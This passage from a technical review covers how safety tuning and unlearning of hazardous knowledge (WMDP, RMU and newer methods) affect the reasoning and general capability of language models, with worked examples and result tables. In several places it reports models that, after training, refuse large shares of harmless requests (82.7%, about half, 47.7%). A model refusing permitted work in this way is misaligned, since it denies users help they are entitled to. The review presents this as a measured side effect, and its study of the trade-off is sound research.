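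To test whether these sentences cause the compliance, Yong and Bach stopped one model at each of them and had it write the sentence again until the excuse was gone. They tracked signals in the model's activations for compliance and for the perceived harmfulness of the request. The original sentences raised the compliance signal by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness signal by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed each signal by 0.2 or less.

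Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison because users can switch their reasoning on and off without changing any weights, so forgetting cannot explain a difference in safety between the two modes. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found that unsafe answers were more common with reasoning on at all four model sizes they tested. The rate rose 9.1 percentage points, from 31.7% to 40.8%, for the model with 1.7 billion parameters. It rose 1.7 points for the largest model, with 8 billion, an increase that chance could explain.

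Reasoning can also support refusals. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and the three safest are all reasoning models. But reasoning training can make models refuse too much. One test in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) asked models to judge short moral questions. In that test, supervised reasoning training raised refusals of harmless questions from 0.5% to 82.7%. Reasoning training evidently disturbs the behaviour that earlier safety training instilled, and sometimes makes models refuse more rather than comply more.

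### The safety tax experiments

*Safety Tax*, by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, measures how much capability a model loses when safety tuning restores its refusals after reasoning training. The team followed a simplified version of the order DeepSeek used for R1, with reasoning training first and safety tuning second. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Alibaba's Qwen 32B, and fine-tuned it in five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses.

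The study compared two kinds of safety data. In DirectRefusal, which was made for the study, the model's reasoning is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other set was a sample from SafeChain, in which long and varied reasoning precedes the answer. Tuning on eight high-end chips took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 minutes with the SafeChain sample.

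Three benchmarks measured reasoning: 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students; the science questions of GPQA; and MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems. For safety, the team asked 1,000 harmful questions from a collection called BeaverTails and used an automatic classifier to count the harmful answers. All figures are percentages:

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average of the three | Harmful answers |
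|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B tuned on direct refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B tuned on refusals with reasoning | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

Tuning on direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points. The tuned model scored 8 points lower than the Qwen model from which s1.1 was built, so safety tuning removed more than reasoning training had added. Tuning on refusals with reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. It reduced the rate of harmful answers by 29.6 points (misstated as 29.1 in the paper's text), but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions, nearly twice Qwen's original rate.

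The smaller loss is less certain than the larger one, because the average gives the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH500. The model tuned on SafeChain solved three fewer AIME problems than before, which accounts for nearly half of the 7.1 points. The classifier's definition of harm is also broad. One example in the paper is a request for a Spanish swear word beginning with "f". The original s1.1 gave one after long reasoning, the SafeChain version wrongly concluded that there was no equivalent, and the DirectRefusal version refused.

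The team repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, using only GPQA to measure reasoning. Training on direct refusals lowered accuracy by about 15 points on each. On a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, SafeChain data lowered accuracy by only 1 point, but it reduced the rate of harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On the other model, LIMO, SafeChain data lowered accuracy by 8 points, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

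The team used supervised fine-tuning in all these experiments and left open whether its result would carry over to reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek had used for its own safety stage.

### Why safety tuning damages reasoning

The size of the loss depends on how much safety data the developer uses. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tuned the smaller s1.1-7B on different amounts of DirectRefusal data in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, which shares an author with *Safety Tax*. Accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of examples rose from 100 to 600. But just 10 examples raised the average share of safe responses on three safety tests from 38.3% to 89.3%, compared with 99.5% for the full 1,000. Much of the loss in the original experiment may therefore come from training long after the model had learned to refuse.

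Researchers have proposed three explanations for the damage. One is forgetting, in which the tuning interferes with older abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to forgetting.

A second possibility is that a model that sees the same one-line thought in thousands of safety examples might learn to think briefly about everything. This fits the contrast between DirectRefusal and SafeChain, but training on reasoned refusals is sometimes nearly as damaging as training on direct ones. Xie and colleagues also tuned s1.1-7B on STAR-1 and R1-ACT, two datasets whose responses reason about the request. The model's average score on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 40.7% with STAR-1 and to 21.1% with R1-ACT, compared with 18.5% with direct refusals.

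Xie and colleagues attribute the loss in reasoning to a mismatch between the safety data and the model's own way of writing. Other models or people usually write the safety examples, and learning to imitate them pulls the model away from the style in which it learned to reason. In *Safety Tax*, a model trained on SafeChain lost only 1 point, which supports this idea because the SafeChain reasoning came from a larger model in the same DeepSeek family. Results for STAR-1 are also consistent with it. Training on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points, but in tests by Sun, Liu and colleagues it lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 by only 4, although the two teams used different benchmarks.

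### Rewriting safety data in the model's own words

If mismatch is the cause, a developer can reduce it by having the model rewrite the safety data before training on them. Xie and colleagues call their version distribution-grounded refinement (DGR). They instruct the model to put the reasoning from each safety example into its own words, and then the answer. A filter restores the original text wherever a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or contains phrases suggesting that the model is commenting on the instruction instead of following it. The model is then fine-tuned as usual.

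| Model and safety data | Reasoning before tuning | After tuning on original data | After tuning on rewritten data | Safe responses, original → rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 → 96.3 |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 → 98.1 |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 → 98.4 |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 97.0 → 93.9 |

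Rewriting the data recovered about three-quarters of the loss from direct refusals on the 7-billion-parameter model and about three-fifths on the larger one. It recovered only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. Even with rewritten data, the models finished 8 to 15 points below their starting scores.

To show that mismatch drives the loss, the team kept the number of examples at 600 and increased the share that were rewritten from none to all. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's answers to mathematics problems became more similar to those it gave before safety tuning. The 29.0% figure differs from the 16.4% reported for 600 unrewritten examples in the earlier experiment, perhaps because the benchmarks were different. The similarity scores are weak evidence, since a model that can no longer solve a problem will write a different answer. The rise in accuracy is better evidence that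 rewriting helps. But rewriting probably also replaces DirectRefusal's single fixed thought with many different ones, so variety may matter as much as familiarity.

In one experiment, the method caused no loss of reasoning ability. The team used QLoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters, leaves the model's own weights unchanged, and needs much less memory than training the whole model. With rewritten data, s1.1-7B averaged 59.2% on the reasoning tests, 1.4 points above its starting score, and gave safe responses to 98.7% of the safety prompts. With the original data, the same procedure left all three safety scores exactly as they were before training, so it seems to have taught the model nothing. The result needs a second test because one dataset worked almost perfectly and the other had no effect.

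Safety tuning can also make models refuse harmless requests. Before tuning, s1.1-7B refused none of the prompts in XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous. After tuning on the original DirectRefusal or STAR-1 data, it refused about half of them.

### Projecting safety updates away from general abilities

Gradient projection follows from the forgetting explanation. It changes the training steps and leaves the safety data as they are. A two-weight model is enough to show how it works. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) for general tasks and (2, −4) for safety. Ordinary safety training moves the weights a little way against the safety gradient, so with a step size of 0.01 they change by (−0.02, +0.04). To estimate the effect on each loss, multiply each weight's change by the matching entry in that loss's gradient,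 then add:

safety loss: 2 × (−0.02) + (−4) × 0.04 = −0.20

general loss: 1 × (−0.02) + 1 × 0.04 = +0.02

The model becomes safer and slightly worse at general tasks. Projection first removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along the general one:

(2, −4) − [(2 × 1 + (−4) × 1) ÷ (1² + 1²)] × (1, 1) = (2, −4) + (1, 1) = (3, −3)

The weights now change by (−0.03, +0.03). The general loss stays the same, because −0.03 and +0.03 cancel, and the safety loss falls by 0.18. The developer has given up a tenth of the safety gain to avoid the damage. If the safety gradient had been (−1, −1), exactly opposite to the general one, projection would have left (0, 0), and the model would have learned nothing. The calculation is an approximation that holds only for small steps, so a little damage can build up over a long training run.

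Sun, Zhang and colleagues call their method orthogonal gradient projection. They compute general gradients from 100 to 200 examples each of helpful and truthful answers, and remove both directions from every safety gradient. The general gradients shift as the weights change, so the method recomputes them every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the kind of training. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant, after two stages of safety training:

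| Benchmark | Before | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (refusing harmful requests) | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording) | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 |
| GPQA | 34.18 | 30.98 | 31.31 |
| MMLU | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 |

Projection nearly eliminated the loss on IFEval and halved the loss on AdvGLUE. It barely helped on GPQA, and on MMLU the model did worse than with ordinary safety training. On the Llama model from the same study, projection cut the loss on IFEval from 24 points to 9.6 and kept the refusal score at 94.5. Blending with the original weights preserved more of the IFEval score but lowered the refusal score much more.

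The method protects only the abilities its examples represent. In a further experiment on Qwen, safety training with only the examples of helpful answers lowered the model's score on a test of short factual questions from 3.33% to 1.94%. With only the truthful examples, the model scored 3.17% on that test but lost 2.6 points on IFEval. With both, it kept its factual score and lost 0.9 points on IFEval.

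*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a method that preserves how each layer of the network responds to inputs from general tasks. A layer multiplies a list of input numbers by its weights. Suppose a layer has the two weights above and general tasks always give it two equal numbers, such as (1, 1). Changing the weights by (−0.03, +0.03) leaves the output for those inputs unchanged but changes the output for (0, 1) by 0.03. The set of weight changes that don't affect the outputs for the protected inputs is called a null space.

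The team ran 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and programming through the model to find which input directions each layer uses. Real inputs use every direction at least slightly, so the method treats those with very little activity as free. Training then uses reinforcement learning, with an automatic safety classifier as the judge, and projects every update into the free directions. The results for two ordinary assistants, in percentages, are:

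| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after | Llama3-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (successful harmful requests) | 13.83 → 0.50 | 7.50 → 0.18 |
| MMLU | 71.71 → 71.74 | 63.79 → 63.64 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 94.35 → 94.33 | 96.15 → 93.23 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.65 → 81.96 | 75.44 → 76.42 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 74.80 → 75.05 | 27.55 → 27.10 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 37.80 → 39.00 | 5.70 → 5.00 |
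| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 24.07 → 24.05 | 13.37 → 13.43 |

The Qwen model lost at most a few hundredths of a point on any of these tests. The Llama model lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, slightly more than the maximum of 2.67 reported in the paper's text, and 0.7 points on OlympiadBench, an eighth of its score. Projection makes each training step take about 5% to 8% longer.

The method still trades safety against capability, however. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their general ability but became less safe, because protecting more directions leaves fewer free for learning to refuse. They also did not test the method on reasoning models, so their results do not show whether it would prevent the 30-point losses reported in *Safety Tax*.

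### Rewarding safe reasoning

SAVeR², a method for reasoning models by Sun, Liu and colleagues, combines projection with reinforcement learning. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on just 100 examples, in each of which the model assesses a request, explains what is wrong with it, refuses, and suggests something safer. The developer then picks practice problems of moderate difficulty, because a model learns little from problems it already solves.

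During reinforcement learning, the model trains on a mix of harmful requests, harmless requests and reasoning problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores each response to a harmful request on four criteria: whether the reasoning considers safety, whether the whole response avoids harmful content, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether it offers useful advice. The team calls these rewards verifiable, but strictly speaking only the rewards for reasoning problems are, because a program can check a mathematical answer or run the code. The safety scores are GPT-4o's judgements, based on guidelines written in advance for each request.

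SAVeR² uses projection only when a safety update would harm reasoning, in which case it removes the conflicting part, as in the two-weight example. If the safety gradient were (4, −2), a step against it would also improve general tasks, so SAVeR² would leave the gradient unchanged. The method of Sun, Zhang and colleagues would still reduce it to (3, −3).

The team tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on two mathematics tests, two programming tests and MMLU. The average score rose from 45.9% to 47.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight safety measures rose from 44.0% to 92.8%.

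Scores on some benchmarks fell, which these averages do not show. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, and the 14-billion one dropped 3 points on MMLU. Without a single extra AIME problem, the larger model's average would have ended slightly below its starting point. Removing projection lowered the middle model's score by 2.5 points on MATH500 and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench, so projection contributes only part of the benefit.

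The larger drawback of SAVeR² is that the model refuses more harmless requests. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of the harmless prompts in three tests of over-refusal. SAVeR² raised this to 47.7%, and further training on harmless requests brought it down to 22.3%. The safety scores published beside the reasoning results match those of the version without that further training, so the nearly unchanged exam scores belong to the model that refused almost half of the harmless prompts.

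Reinforcement learning without such protection can reduce capability more. Latif and colleagues applied a standard form of it to VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. The model then solved ten fewer of 200 mathematics problems, and its unsafe responses barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%. The team's own method makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model at each step, scores their responses to 30 training prompts, and moves the weights towards the best copies while pulling them back towards the original. It lowered unsafe responses to 9.9%, and the model solved one fewer mathematics problem. The two runs used different amounts of data, so they do not show that one kind of training is better than the other. The team did not measure over-refusal.

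### Where the measured loss reaches zero

The order of training may matter as much as the method. Yong and Bach added safety examples to the 1,000 problems used to train s1.1-7B and repeated that training from the start. With only 50 examples from STAR-1, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and lost no accuracy on GPQA or MATH500. When Xie and colleagues trained the finished s1.1-7B on all of STAR-1, its reasoning accuracy fell by 17 points. The experiments differ in both the order of training and the amount of safety data, so either could explain the gap.

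All the results with no measured loss come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer: null-space training on Qwen2.5-7B, rewritten data with QLoRA on s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach's mixed training on the same model, and SAVeR² at 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, where some scores fell but the average did not. At 32 billion parameters, a loss of 8 points remained with rewritten data.

Sun, Liu and colleagues ran the largest test, on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, using 1,024 specialised chips. On a test of safety in both reasoning and answers, the share of responses whose reasoning correctly identified the risk rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The model's MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, but the comparison includes no scores for mathematics or programming, the abilities that reasoning training adds. R1 dates from January 2025, and none of the teams tested its remedy on a leading model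 from 2026. The results for each remedy also come from the team that designed it.

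## Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Safety tuning teaches a model to withhold knowledge that it still has, so anyone who gets past the refusals can obtain that knowledge. Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. If it works, a jailbreak is of little use because the model can no longer supply the answer.

A drawback of unlearning is that much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, serving both legitimate and harmful purposes. Some loss of capability is therefore intended, and the practical question is how far that loss spreads beyond the dangerous material.

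Most measurements of that spread go back to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced both a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it.

### The WMDP test

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. Because a public test of actual weapons knowledge would help attackers, specialists wrote questions on the precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge.

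In biology, for example, the team distinguished three levels of knowledge. A model should keep the lowest, general biology such as the function of mitochondria. WMDP tests the middle level, expert virology. It leaves out the top level, instructions for making a weapon, but the team expected a model that lost the middle level to lose much of the top one too. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts looked for sensitive content, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against American export controls.

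Random guessing would score 25% on WMDP, so the ideal unlearned model would score about 25% there and as well as before on MMLU and MT-Bench. According to Li and colleagues, a low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score does not prove that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Their method also lowered the model's scores on a private set of especially hazardous biology questions, which is some evidence that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the private ones.

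### How RMU works

The unlearning method is called CUT in one version of the paper and RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) in others. The two share a basic design, but CUT uses a list of topic keywords to set the direction in which it pushes the model, while RMU picks the direction at random.

RMU needs a forget set of text the model should lose and a retain set of text on which it should stay unchanged. The biology forget set consisted of the research papers from which the specialists had written WMDP questions. For the cybersecurity forget set, the team searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms related to hacking and kept only the passages that a language model rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for offensive technical content. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

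The method works on the model's activations. It compares two copies of the model, one that training changes and one that stays frozen, at a single chosen layer:

forget loss = average over tokens in hazardous text of ‖a_new − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over tokens in harmless text of ‖a_new − a_old‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

a_new is the activation in the copy being trained, and a_old is the activation in the frozen copy. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed during training, c sets how far to push, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The forget loss pulls every activation on hazardous text towards the same long, meaningless vector, which the later layers cannot use. The retain loss keeps activations on harmless text where they were. Circuit breakers pair two losses in the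 same way, but they only turn harmful activations away from their original direction.

A model with two numbers per activation is enough to follow one update. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token in a hazardous passage has the activation (4, −3), and its forget loss is

(4 − 6)² + (−3 − 8)² = 4 + 121 = 125

The two copies are identical before the first update, so the retain loss is zero and only the forget loss affects that update. Suppose the update moves the hazardous activation to (4, −2), which lowers the forget loss to 104. The same weight change moves a harmless token's activation from (1, 2) to (1, 2.1), which gives a retain loss of 0.01.

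The next update depends on α, which Li and colleagues set to 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for a larger model, Yi-34B. At 5,000, the harmless token's small shift adds 50 to the total loss, more than the 21-point reduction from the hazardous token, so the update mostly pushes the harmless activation back. At 7, the shift adds only 0.07, so the update does little to reverse it. The two values are not directly comparable because activations differ in size between models, but they show how the developer balances forgetting against damage.

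Each update adjusts only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory and makes the method usable on large models. Updates alternate between biology and cybersecurity.

Li and colleagues did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they were unsure that the reduction in risk would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. They used the chemistry questions only for measurement.

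### What the 2024 models lost

The table gives the results from the CUT version of the paper, which breaks down the MMLU scores by subject. All figures except the MT-Bench scores are percentages.

| Test | Zephyr-7B, before → after | Yi-34B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
| WMDP chemistry (not unlearned) | 44.2 → 40.5 | 54.4 → 50.2 |
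| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.20 | 7.65 → 7.11 |

After unlearning, Yi-34B and Zephyr-7B both scored close to chance on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Yi-34B lost 3.9 points on MMLU and about half a point on MT-Bench, while Zephyr-7B lost 1.5 points on MMLU and 0.13 on MT-Bench.

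These losses were small by the standards of the time. Li and colleagues also applied three older unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B, and all three badly damaged the model without removing much of the hazardous knowledge. LLMU reduced it to 45.2% on MMLU and 1.00 on MT-Bench, the lowest possible score, but the model still answered 59.5% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. SCRUB cut the MT-Bench score to 1.43. SSD, which weakens the parameters that matter most for the forget set, preserved more conversational ability, scoring 5.48, but lowered MMLU to 41.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to SCRUB and SSD, which Li's team had to adapt from methods designed for image classifiers.

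The later version of the paper, which uses RMU and a revised benchmark, reports smaller losses. Yi-34B fell from 72.6% to 70.6% on MMLU and from 7.65 to 7.59 on MT-Bench, while its hazardous biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. Mixtral-8x7B, a third model, lost 1.1 points on MMLU. The starting scores differ slightly between the versions, so before-and-after comparisons are valid only within one version.

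### How an average hides the damage

Yi-34B's loss of 3.9 points on MMLU hides much larger losses in virology and computer security. If each of the 57 subjects counts equally, those two losses lower the average by:

virology: (56.6 − 27.7) ÷ 57 = 28.9 ÷ 57 ≈ 0.5 points

computer security: (84 − 46) ÷ 57 = 38 ÷ 57 ≈ 0.7 points

A model could lose nearly all its knowledge of introductory virology and almost half its computer security score, and its MMLU average would fall by only 1.2 points. The drop is even smaller if the average is taken over questions instead of subjects, because both subjects have fewer questions than most.

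Unlearning severely reduced Yi-34B's scores in subjects close to the hazardous topics and slightly reduced them elsewhere. Its average score fell by 3.9 points, or about 222 points summed over all 57 subjects. Virology, computer security, college biology and college computer science account for 88 of those points. The remaining 134 are spread over the other 53 subjects, an average of about 2.5 points each. The same method lowered Zephyr-7B's scores in those 53 subjects by an average of about 0.7 points each.

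The local damage looks worse after correcting for guessing. Random guessing yields a score of about 25% on a four-option test, so only the points above 25 reflect knowledge. CUT reduced Yi-34B's margin above 25 from 51.3 points to 5.9 on hazardous biology, and from 31.6 to 2.7 on the virology questions in MMLU. Both are losses of about nine-tenths, so CUT removed introductory virology as thoroughly as the expert knowledge it targeted.

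The trade-off was worse in cybersecurity, where unlearning lowered Yi-34B's score by 16.6 points on the hazardous test and by 38 points on the ordinary computer security test. This is partly because the model had scored only 45.8% on the hazardous questions before unlearning, so there was little to remove, but it had a good deal of ordinary computer security knowledge.

Li and colleagues attribute the local damage to the retain set. Its Wikipedia articles on general subjects contain little virology, so the retain loss did not protect the model's knowledge of that field. The team had also assembled retain sets from biology papers and general programming text, but unlearning worked less well with them because they resembled the forget set, and training on them risked reteaching the model the hazardous material.

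Unlearning can also lower scores in neighbouring subjects when the removed knowledge is unrelated to weapons. In a separate experiment, the team used CUT to remove school and professional subjects from Zephyr-7B. Unlearning physics lowered its physics score from 38.8% to 22.2%. Its score on mathematics, the nearest subject, fell only from 34.6% to 33.5%, but it had little room to fall because guessing would score about 25%. Unlearning international and professional law lowered the score on those subjects from 56.7% to 22.9% and the score on jurisprudence from 71.3% to 32.4%. In the RMU version, jurisprudence still fell to 37.0%.

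To limit the harm, Li and colleagues suggest that a developer could give the public the unlearned model and give the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The developer would have to verify who those users are and what they intend. The arrangement would spare established specialists most of the harm, but students and small firms would probably still bear it.

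### Weaknesses of the benchmark

Some WMDP questions test knowledge that does little harm. In their work on circuit breakers and unlearning, Easley and Farquhar therefore set a target range for the cybersecurity questions instead of aiming for 25%, the score expected from guessing. They base the range on how often a model following an ideal policy would still answer. By this standard, a model that does no better than guessing on any question has forgotten too much.

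The test's contents support that view. Li and colleagues' breakdown of 2,225 cybersecurity questions seems to predate the final count. It lists 295 questions on background knowledge and 1,090 that involve reading assembly code, program functions or network packets. People who defend computer systems read all of these daily. The team acknowledges that some of the biology areas covered consist mainly of knowledge that an unskilled person can readily find online.

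How well the forget set matches the questions also varies by subject. The biology forget set contains the papers behind the questions, so a drop in score partly reflects the unlearning of those papers and may overstate how much related knowledge the model has lost. The private biology questions reduce this concern but do not eliminate it. The cybersecurity forget set was collected by keyword search, so its passages may not cover what the questions test. Unlearning hacking tutorials may do little to remove the model's ability to read assembly code, or may remove it only by damaging its general understanding of code.

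Li and colleagues list further limits. Multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a model would give timely, usable help to somebody planning an attack. A model may also have memorised the papers behind the biology questions without understanding them. The test also stays fixed as the threats change.

### Newer unlearning methods

Later methods attack the two problems that RMU left, the loss in neighbouring subjects and the gibberish that unlearned models often produce.

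Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, use the null-space idea that Niu and colleagues applied to safety tuning. Their method, UUE, leaves the model's weights unchanged and inserts small modules, called adapters, into its middle layers. Each adapter multiplies the activation passing through it by a matrix that initially has no effect. UUE then calculates a change to the matrix that pushes activations on hazardous text towards the opposite of those that would best support the original answer, allowing only changes that barely affect activations on the retain set.

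The proof that the method preserves useful knowledge also shows that it cannot remove hazardous knowledge that the model stores in the same directions. For example, if retained text always produces activations with two equal entries, such as (1, 1), the adapter can alter a hazardous token with the activation (3, 1) but not one with the activation (2, 2). For dual-use subjects, where the overlap is likely to be large, a developer must loosen the protection or leave some of the hazard in place.

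*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga et al., 2026) introduces GUARD-IT, a method that requires no training or weight changes. GUARD-IT sorts the forget set into clusters by topic and stores the average activation of each cluster as a direction. A small separate model then checks whether each user request resembles any cluster. If not, the main model answers as usual. If so, GUARD-IT subtracts a multiple of the stored direction from the activations at one layer and rescales the result to its original length. For example, with an activation of (3, 4), a stored direction of (5, 0) and a strength of 0.2, the subtraction gives (2, 4), and rescaling to a length of 5 gives about (2.2, 4.5). This turns the activation away from the hazardous topic while keeping its length, so the later layers still work normally.

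Here are the published scores for RMU and the newer methods, in percentages:

| Method | Tested by | Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| UUE-L (a smaller variant of UUE) | Wang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 64.5 → 35.8 | 44.5 → 33.1 | 60.8 → 49.3 |
| GUARD-IT | Turani and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | not given | 43.1 → 26.5 | 58.9 → 58.1 |
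| RMU | Li and colleagues | Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| UUE | Wang and colleagues | Yi-34B | 75.3 → 45.2 | 49.7 → 27.4 | 72.6 → 71.0 |
| RMU | Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 70.8 → 46.9 | 47.2 → 28.3 | 63.1 → 57.2 |
| UUE | Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 70.8 → 31.6 | 47.2 → 22.9 | 63.1 → 59.0 |

The paper by Wang and colleagues almost certainly swaps Llama-3-8B's two starting WMDP scores by mistake, giving 47.2% for biology instead of 70.8%. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) measured 66.9% on the biology questions for the same model, which is much closer to 70.8%.

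On Llama-3-8B, UUE removed more hazardous knowledge than RMU and lost less on MMLU, 4.1 points against 5.9. The comparison on Yi-34B is doubtful. Wang and colleagues report that after RMU the model scored 29.0% on cybersecurity and 70.6% on MMLU, the same as Li and colleagues report, but they give 51.2% on biology where Li and colleagues give 30.7%. If Li and colleagues' figure is right, RMU removed far more hazardous biology knowledge than UUE did and lost only 0.4 points more on MMLU.

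On Zephyr-7B, the UUE variant lost 11.5 points on MMLU. RMU lost 18.4 in the same tests, though its own paper reported a loss of one point. Wang and colleagues write that their MMLU measurements focus on subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, but they do not make clear whether they averaged only those subjects. If they did, that would explain much of the gap and make their numbers a better guide than the usual average to damage in those subjects.

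GUARD-IT has the best cybersecurity result on Zephyr-7B, with an MMLU loss of less than a point. The design would be expected to produce a small loss, because most exam questions never trigger its check. In tests with facts about fictional authors, the check fired on 86% of the relevant questions and 1% of unrelated ones. But the small model that runs the check places texts on the same topic close together, so an ordinary question about computer security may well resemble the hazardous material and trigger the check, and an MMLU average would hide this effect. GUARD-IT also leaves the knowledge in the weights, and Turani and colleagues intend it for companies that keep their models' weights private.

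The evidence that unlearning can avoid a loss of general capability is strongest for Easley and Farquhar's method, LIRA. They train a classifier to recognise, from the model's activations, whether a request belongs to the hazardous domain. They then train the model's earlier layers until the classifier can no longer tell, retrain the classifier, and repeat. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy fell by 21.2 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, while MMLU scores rose by 0.1 and 3.1 points. RMU did about as well on Gemma in the same tests, with a 24.0-point fall in cybersecurity accuracy and the same MMLU score as LIRA.

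Unlike most teams, Easley and Farquhar also tested material close to the forget set, and found no measurable loss on general computing questions. Those questions are still some distance from hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues based their general computing material on a corpus that covers subjects such as databases, operating systems and web development. Introductory computer security, where CUT damaged Yi-34B most, is much closer to hacking.

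Other work tries to avoid using a retain set. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) argue in *SHRED* that developers rarely have an ideal one and that any chosen set biases the model towards the subjects it covers. They use only the forget set, on the theory that only some of its words carry the knowledge. In a sentence about an obscure event, names and dates are relatively hard for a model to predict, while the grammar is easy. SHRED lowers the probability of the original word at the hardest positions and trains the model to keep its old predictions everywhere else.

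Hu and colleagues also found a loss of general ability when they tested SHRED on four other benchmarks. On RWKU, which tests forgetting of facts about real-world entities, SHRED lowered the model's recall of the chosen facts from 80.1 to 27.7. It also lowered general ability from 63.5 to 56.5, on a combined score for MMLU and tests of reasoning, truthfulness, trivia and fluency. RMU with a retain set left recall higher, at 35.0, and lowered general ability further, to 46.5.

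The newer methods have not clearly outperformed RMU on WMDP. UUE beats RMU on Llama-3-8B but may not on Yi-34B, and LIRA and RMU perform almost equally on Gemma. GUARD-IT's advantage on Zephyr-7B comes from not changing the model's weights. All the models in these WMDP tests date from 2023 and 2024.

### Losses in conversation

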